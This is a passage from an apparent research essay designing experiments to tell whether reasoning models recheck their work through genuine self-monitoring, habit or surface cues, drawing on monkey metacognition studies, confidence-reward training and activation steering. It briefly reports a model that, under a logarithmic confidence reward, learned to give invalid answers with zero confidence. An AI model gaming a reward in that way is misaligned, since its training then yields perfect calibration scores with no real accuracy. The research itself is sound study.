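In the first row, d′ stays at 1 while c rises from −0.5 to 0.5. In the second, d′ is zero at both prices. A model that follows public cues could also produce the first row if those cues are good signs of error. Changing the price can therefore distinguish habit from self-monitoring and cue-following, but distinguishing those two from each other requires an outside reader.

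You et al. found that models hardly adjusted their requests for help to the payoffs. If a model ignores the penalty for rechecking in this test, it could still recheck more often after errors, and the condition without a penalty would be enough to show that. A model might also avoid the word "wait" but check just as much, so scorers should look for the checking itself. If the penalty changes d′ as well as c, the instruction has affected more than the threshold. Servajean and Servajean saw changes of this kind in GPT-5.

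### Easy problems that look hard

The monkeys in the contrast illusion bet differently on clearer pictures, although they remembered them no better. *Knowing Ourselves Together* describes an experiment in which human witnesses were misled even more. When they tried to recognise faces they had seen before, brighter test photographs made them more confident but less accurate.

For models, the experimenter would vary appearance and actual difficulty separately. "What is 6 + 3 in base 7?" looks trivial, but the models tested by Nguyen and colleagues often got such questions wrong. "Evaluate ln e plus the integral of 2x from 0 to 1" looks technical, but the answer is 1 + 1. The experimenter would write easy-looking and hard-looking versions of many problems, then measure the model's error rate on each version. A paraphrase that leaves the apparent difficulty unchanged would control for the effect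 of rewording.

These are the recheck rates that each explanation predicts, again with invented numbers:

| Problem | Self-monitoring | Public cues | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, looks easy | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Easy, looks hard | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| Hard, looks easy | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Hard, looks hard | 35% | 35% | 25% |

As in the monkeys, a mix of effects from a problem's appearance and its actual difficulty is more likely than either effect alone, so their relative size is more informative than whether each exists. For example, if appearance raises the recheck rate by 15 percentage points and actual difficulty raises it by 5, most of the variation in rechecking would follow appearance.

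The main danger is that a version that looks harder may actually be harder. Extra notation gives the model more to copy and more chances to make mistakes, just as brightness changed the witnesses' accuracy. The experimenter should discard any pair of versions with clearly different error rates.

A strong effect of actual difficulty wouldn't establish a private signal either, because working on a hard problem may produce contradictions and impossible values in the trace, where anyone can read them. This design is therefore better at detecting a reliance on appearance than at proving self-monitoring.

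### An outside reader

Middlebrooks tested whether reaction time, which an observer could also measure, explained the monkeys' bets. The corresponding test for a model leaves the trace unchanged and compares the model's rechecks with an outside reader's estimates of how likely the work is to be wrong. It checks whether the model's chance of rechecking predicts errors better than the reader does, or at least improves the reader's prediction.

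Suppose the reader gives each of 400 states a 20% chance of being wrong, and 80 of them are. The model rechecks 32 of the wrong states and 64 of the right ones. Its work is wrong in 33% of the states it rechecks and 16% of those it doesn't. The rechecks therefore contain information that the reader missed, as self-monitoring predicts. If the model only followed public cues that the reader had weighed properly, both figures would be about 20%. If the rechecks were habitual, they wouldn't predict errors even without accounting for the reader's ratings.

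The result of a text-only test depends heavily on who reads the text. Yuan and colleagues found that a classifier using surface features of the text separated right from wrong solutions with an area under the curve of only 0.59, far below that of their internal probe. But the classifier didn't check the mathematics, so the gap doesn't show that the text lacked the information the probe used. A capable reader might have found many of the errors by working through the solutions.

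A stronger reader can judge an answer better than the model that wrote it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that, when two models were trained to predict whether answers were right, Qwen2.5-72B was consistently better than Llama3-70B at judging Llama's own answers. A model can therefore have private signals and still judge its answers less accurately than a good reader, so the important question is whether its rechecks add anything to the reader's estimate.

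A reader may also succeed by relying on which questions it finds hard itself. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. Probes trained on another model's activations often predicted the first model's correctness about as well. One reason is that the models were either both right or both wrong on roughly 75% to 80% of questions.

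Among the remaining questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics. The researchers read the activations before the model had written any answer, so a private signal could still arise later, partway through a derivation. But nearly all the research on rechecks uses mathematics, where private signals may be hardest to find. An outside-reader test should include problems that depend on recalling facts, and should separately report results for the questions on which the two models differ.

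Different models would be better readers than a fresh copy of the same model. A copy would have exactly the same abilities, but it would also process nearly the same text in nearly the same way, so it could reproduce the signals the test is supposed to isolate. If it agreed with the original's rechecks, it would be unclear whether they shared a public cue or a private signal. The copy would also see the trace in the user's turn, and Tsui found that this alone can change how a model handles an error.

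## Which tests need control over training or activations?

An experimenter with access to a model's weights can train the model to recheck for a chosen reason, or change a signal inside it while keeping the text the same. Each of the four designs below uses one of these methods. Three involve new training runs, so most researchers would have to use small open-weight models.

### Models that recheck for a known reason

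The results predicted for habit, cue-following and self-monitoring in each text-only test could be wrong. Experimenters can check these predictions by running the tests on reference models, which are models they have set up to recheck for a reason they chose.

The experimenter lets a small model solve several thousand problems and removes any rechecks from its traces. Wherever a trace states a result, the experimenter forces the model to answer 20 times to see whether the work is wrong. The experimenter then adds rechecks to three copies of the traces, at random in the first, after a surface cue (such as a result containing a fraction) in the second, and where most forced answers are wrong in the third. Fine-tuning on each copy gives one reference model. This needn't take much data, since Kim and colleagues changed how often models express doubt with only 800 traces.

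Suppose the work is wrong at 20% of these points, and fractions appear at half of the wrong points and a quarter of the right ones. All three models can then recheck equally often, at 30% of points:

| Rule for rechecking | Rechecks after wrong work | Rechecks after right work | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| After a fraction | 50% | 25% | 0.67 |
| When the forced answer is wrong | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |

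The last row assumes that the model learns its rule imperfectly. The fraction model is the most useful of the three because it looks sensitive to errors until the tests account for fractions.

The model in the last row could be another cue-follower. Wrong forced answers are more common on hard problems, so the model might learn to recheck when a problem looks hard. To prevent this, the experimenter can have an outside reader rate every point, and train only on pairs of one wrong and one right point that received the same rating. The model then has to learn the rule from something the reader missed. If it can't, it may have no usable private signal in these problems, or it may need more examples.

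The model should also be trained on its own traces, so that internal signals it had while writing them, such as a near tie between two digits, occur again in its activations. These signals might not occur with another model's traces.

Whoever scores the tests shouldn't know which model is which. A scorer who guessed would correctly match three models to three rules one time in six. With three models of each kind, trained from different random starting points, the chance of guessing all nine correctly is 1 in 1,680.

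Real models probably mix habit with other causes of rechecking, so the tests should also include models that mix rules. A model that follows the random rule 80% of the time and the error rule 20% of the time would recheck 38% of wrong states and 28% of right ones. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 340 wrong states and 340 right ones.

If the tests can't distinguish the random model from the error model, a null result on R1 could mean that R1 rechecks from habit or that the tests are too weak. If they classify the fraction model as self-monitoring, a positive result on R1 is just as hard to interpret. A battery that fails in either way can't show whether other models monitor themselves. Even a battery that passes could misclassify R1, because R1 may recheck for a reason that none of the reference models has.

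### Training for calibrated confidence

Several recent training methods could help to build the error model. The closest is by Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, who started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. They stopped each trace at several points, forced several answers at each, and trained a probe to predict the share of right ones. The reasoning model's reward was

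R = ±1 for the final answer + λ × (average probe reading at good points − average probe reading at bad points)

A point is good if at least half of its forced answers are right. The second term rewards the model for activations that let the probe separate good points from bad ones within the same trace.

On the 2024 AIME, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points, compared with 11 after training on outcome reward alone. A smaller gap doesn't show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because a model that is right half the time could close the gap by being 50% confident in everything. A more informative experiment took a vote among many attempts at each question. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%, compared with 71.9% to 72.3% after outcome reward alone. Question difficulty can't explain these gains, because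 each vote is among attempts at the same question, but the gains are small.

This reward doesn't teach the model to do anything when its confidence is low. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained models to write a special "uncertain" mark while reasoning about factual questions. The rewards were:

| | No mark | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
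| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

A mark loses 1.5 points if the answer is right and gains 2 if it is wrong, so marking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1.5/3.5, or about 43%. Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers that were marked rose from 38% to 59%, while accuracy rose from 18% to 29%. The study's better-known figure of 88% is for the mark combined with a probe.

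The training also changed the model's late layers considerably, while training it to state a confidence score after its answer left its activations almost unchanged. Guo, Gu and colleagues conclude that the mark depends on a new internal state. A reference model built this way would be useful for checking the tests, but it might detect errors quite differently from a model that learned to recheck through outcome reward.

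The formula for rewarding stated confidence also matters. The reward for stating a confidence of q was 2q − q² after a right answer and −q² after a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is s, the expected reward is 2qs − q². This is highest when q equals s, so a model does best by stating its honest estimate of s.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares a reward of this kind with a logarithmic one, in a toy task where good guesses are right about a third of the time. With the logarithmic reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, so it had perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

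For example, if the reward is one point for a right answer plus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest model with a 34% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.34 − 0.64 = −0.30, which is less than the 0 earned by a model that is certain to be wrong and says so. Under the squared formula, the honest model's expected reward is 0.34², or 0.12. Anyone building a reference model should therefore check that it can still solve problems. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence stated in the answer and also during the reasoning, which is closer to where rechecks occur.

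### Problems where no recheck was ever rewarded

Testing whether self-monitoring transfers to a new subject requires control over training. The monkeys trained by Kornell and colleagues carried their betting over from perceptual judgements to memory before they could have learned which memories to distrust. In a similar test for a model, the experimenter would apply outcome reward only to mathematics, then measure recheck sensitivity in mathematics and in another subject where rechecks had never affected a reward, such as history, using questions that combine several facts. The finished models that companies release are unsuitable because their training usually covers many subjects. A base model with a public training record, such as the OLMo-3 base model, would be a better starting point.

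These are invented values of d′ before and after training:

| What training strengthens | Mathematics | History |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Response to cues specific to mathematics | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Self-monitoring | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.5 → 0.9 |

The starting values are above zero because pretraining text already links "wait" to mistakes.

Some cues would transfer too. A model could recheck after writing "I think" in any subject, much as betting low after a slow answer could have worked for the monkeys. A stricter version of the test reverses a known cue. If fractions usually accompany errors in the training problems, the new problems can be chosen so that right answers are mostly fractions and wrong answers are mostly whole numbers. A model that had learned to recheck fractions would then recheck right answers more often than wrong ones, and its d′ would be negative.

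A failure to transfer is harder to interpret. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations held extra information about its errors on factual questions but not in mathematics, so training on mathematics may never use the signal needed for history questions.

Wang and colleagues measured something similar. They trained mostly on mathematics and tested the gap between confidence and accuracy elsewhere, in percentage points:

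| Test | Before training | Outcome reward | Outcome reward plus confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 18.2 | 13.0 | 5.1 |
| Logic | 33.6 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Science | 17.7 | 11.0 | 10.2 |

Outcome reward alone improved calibration in all three subjects, and adding the confidence reward made a large further difference only in coding. But the logic result could come from a general drop in confidence. Before training, the probe was overconfident at every level, and accuracy hardly changed, so average confidence must have fallen by at least 17 points. That would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones any better.

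This study also measures confidence with a probe rather than from the model's behavior. On the 2025 AIME, training with outcome reward alone sharply reduced self-correction phrases per token, while the version with the confidence reward largely kept them. If rechecks nearly disappear during training, too few will remain to measure in either subject.

### Penalties for rechecking during training

The experimenter can penalize rechecks through the training reward instead of stating a penalty in the prompt. The size of the penalty changes how likely an error must be before a recheck is worthwhile. The experimenter would train several copies of one model with different penalties and measure d′ and the criterion at regular checkpoints.

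The predictions for penalizing rechecks during training are the same as for stating a penalty in the prompt, except that a self-monitoring model's d′ may also rise. A model loses little by ignoring its error signal when rechecks carry no penalty, so adding one gives it more to gain from using that signal. A cue-follower's d′ could rise for the same reason, so this design also needs an outside reader.

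The most informative schedule might start with free rechecks and add the penalty later. If d′ then rises within a few updates, the model probably had the signal already, as Monkey S may have had before it learned to bet. A slow rise would suggest that the model had to learn the signal through training.

GRPO complicates this design because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each solution's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 solutions to an easy question are right, half of them contain one recheck, and the penalty is 0.001. The rewards are 1 and 0.999, and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the normalized scores are +1 and −1, and the entire training signal for that question comes from the penalty. On hard questions, where some answers are wrong, the same penalty would hardly matter. Training would then teach the model to recheck less on easy questions,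 which would look like sensitivity to error but come from the algorithm. Leaving out the division avoids this.

The safest way to penalise rechecks is probably to have a second model identify them by their content. A penalty on length would also shorten the working-out, and a penalty on particular words would encourage the model to use synonyms.

Sensitivity can also appear to fall because the model has improved. Suppose an early checkpoint makes 20 obvious errors and rechecks 90% of them, and makes 20 subtle errors and rechecks 30%, for a hit rate of 60%. If a later checkpoint makes only 5 obvious errors but the same 20 subtle ones, its hit rate is 42%, even though it is just as good at catching each kind. Testing every checkpoint on the same prefixes solves this problem, but most of those prefixes will then contain another checkpoint's errors, which may lack the private signals that accompany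 a model's own errors. It is therefore worth testing each checkpoint on both the shared prefixes and its own output.

Some of these tests need no new training. Cheng and colleagues suggest tracking their internal measure of confidence through post-training to see whether reinforcement learning strengthens its link to stopping. OLMo-3's public checkpoints would allow this.

### Silencing confidence in monkeys

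None of the designs so far shows whether a particular signal inside the model causes the rechecks. Neuroscientists have tested this kind of causal claim in monkeys by injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences nearby neurons.

*Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization* (Komura et al., 2013) studied the pulvinar, a visual region deep in the brain. According to the review *Cerebral hierarchies*, about 30% of its neurons fired more when monkeys behaved as if they were sure of a decision. When the monkeys could opt out for a smaller reward, weaker firing predicted that they would opt out, even when the stimulus was equally clear. Silencing these neurons made the monkeys opt out more often but did not impair their decisions.

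This shows that the monkeys became readier to opt out, which is a change in criterion, but not that they became worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones. The extra opting out may also have a cause other than confidence. In *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit*, researchers silenced part of the pulvinar on one side of the brain in two monkeys. The monkeys then tended to avoid targets on the opposite side, while their d′ for colours stayed largely intact. So the pulvinar may influence which response a monkey prefers, which could explain some of the extra opting out.

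The 2017 experiment by Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues, in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, is a better precedent for models. Two macaques saw four pictures in a row, reported whether a test picture had been among them, and then bet high or low on their answer. Brain scans linked confidence about the first three pictures to a spot in area 9 of the prefrontal cortex, and confidence about the last picture to one in area 6.

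The researchers then silenced each spot in nine sessions and measured the correlation between being right and betting high:

| Spot silenced | Bets on the first three pictures | Bets on the last picture | Recognition of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 9 | Worse (p = 0.001) | No significant change | No significant change |
| Area 6 | No significant change | Worse (p = 0.046) | No significant change |

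The bets followed accuracy less closely, which is a loss of sensitivity. A general effect such as tiredness can't easily explain this, since each injection affected bets on different pictures. Salt water injections had no effect, and before any injections the monkeys' bets did not depend on how fast they had answered. Miyamoto's *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience* reports a third spot, in area 10. Silencing it impaired the monkeys' confidence judgments about pictures they had not seen, but not their ability to identify those pictures as new.

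The weakest part is the evidence that recognition was unharmed. A change that isn't significant over nine sessions could still be moderate. Intervening in the wrong place can also easily disturb the decision itself. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* used light to suppress a visual area that processes motion, and this biased both the monkeys' choices and their confidence.

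### Weakening confidence in a model

A model allows the same experiment with the text held fixed. The experimenter stops a trace just after the model has stated a result, changes only its activations, and measures how often it rechecks. If h is the activation and v is a direction of length 1 that represents confidence, the strength of the signal is s = h · v. One can weaken it with

h′ = h + k(s̄ − s)v

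where s̄ is the average strength over many states and k runs from 0 to 1. At k = 1, every state has the same strength along this direction, so it no longer carries information about errors.

This differs from ordinary steering, which adds the same amount to every state. Pushing every state towards low confidence should make a self-monitoring model recheck more after right and wrong work alike, which mainly changes its criterion. Weakening the signal should reduce its sensitivity. With the recheck rates from the reference models, the predictions are roughly:

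| Explanation | Before (wrong, right) | Signal removed (wrong, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring through this signal | 70%, 20% | 30%, 30% |
| Public cues | 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% |
| Habit | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |

Self-monitoring also predicts that the intervention won't change the accuracy of the model's first answers. Testing this needs a separate run with the intervention active while the model solves the problem, because the fixed text already contains the first answer. If the model is right about half the time, ruling out a change of more than 2 percentage points takes roughly 4,800 first answers with the intervention and 4,800 without it.

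Cheng and colleagues have come closest to this design. They steered their three models at the last token of an answer and left the earlier text unchanged. Steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word would be "wait" or something similar by 36 to 42 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34.

The direction did more than change the probability of "wait". A second direction, built from the difference between answers that ended the reasoning and answers that didn't, changed that probability about as much but hardly affected the models' stated confidence. The two directions were almost unrelated. Written confidence also had much less effect than internal confidence. Replacing the answer with a confidently worded version barely changed the probability of "wait" in two of the models and lowered it slightly in the third.

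These averages combine right and wrong answers, so, like the pulvinar result, they show a change in how readily the models recheck, not in how well they detect errors. Kumaran and colleagues found the same limitation with abstention. When they steered Gemma, how often it answered changed far more than how accurate its answers were. Splitting the rechecks by whether the answer was right would be an easy first step.

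The result could still be misleading if, for example, the direction represents difficulty instead of error, so the experimenter should build the direction from right and wrong attempts at the same questions, and measure sensitivity within questions too. Cheng and colleagues similarly balanced their high- and low-confidence examples for position in the trace. This removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the steering effect.

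The intervention might also damage the model's ability to read. To control for this, researchers can show the altered model errors in another model's solutions. If it still finds those but no longer rechecks its own errors selectively, it has probably lost a signal about its own work. If it misses both, it may have been finding its own errors by proofreading, or the two abilities may share the same signal.

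Steering can harm reasoning in other ways. Troitskii and colleagues tested four features in an 8-billion-parameter model that, without steering, had 81% accuracy on 100 mathematics problems. Strengthening one feature that promotes "wait" cut accuracy to 61%, while the other three left it between 79% and 84%. When Cheng and colleagues raised Olmo 3's confidence slightly from the first token, its accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When they started steering only after 5,000 tokens, accuracy was 79.2%. Adding a random vector of the same size would show how much of any effect comes from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction.

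A null result would be weak evidence of habit, because the model may represent confidence in several directions and can draw on activations from earlier tokens that the experimenter didn't change. The intervention should therefore cover every token since the suspected error. It should also be tested first on the reference models, where it should flatten the error model's recheck rates and not change those of the other two.

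Results from small models may not hold for large ones. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the same 800 traces helped some models and harmed others, and internal confidence was linked to stopping in only two of the three models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Larger models may have better error signals, or may make so few mistakes that training rarely rewards them for using those signals. Repeating a design at several sizes within one model family would show whether its result changes with scale. The intervention on activations is the easiest to repeat on a very large model because it doesn't require training.
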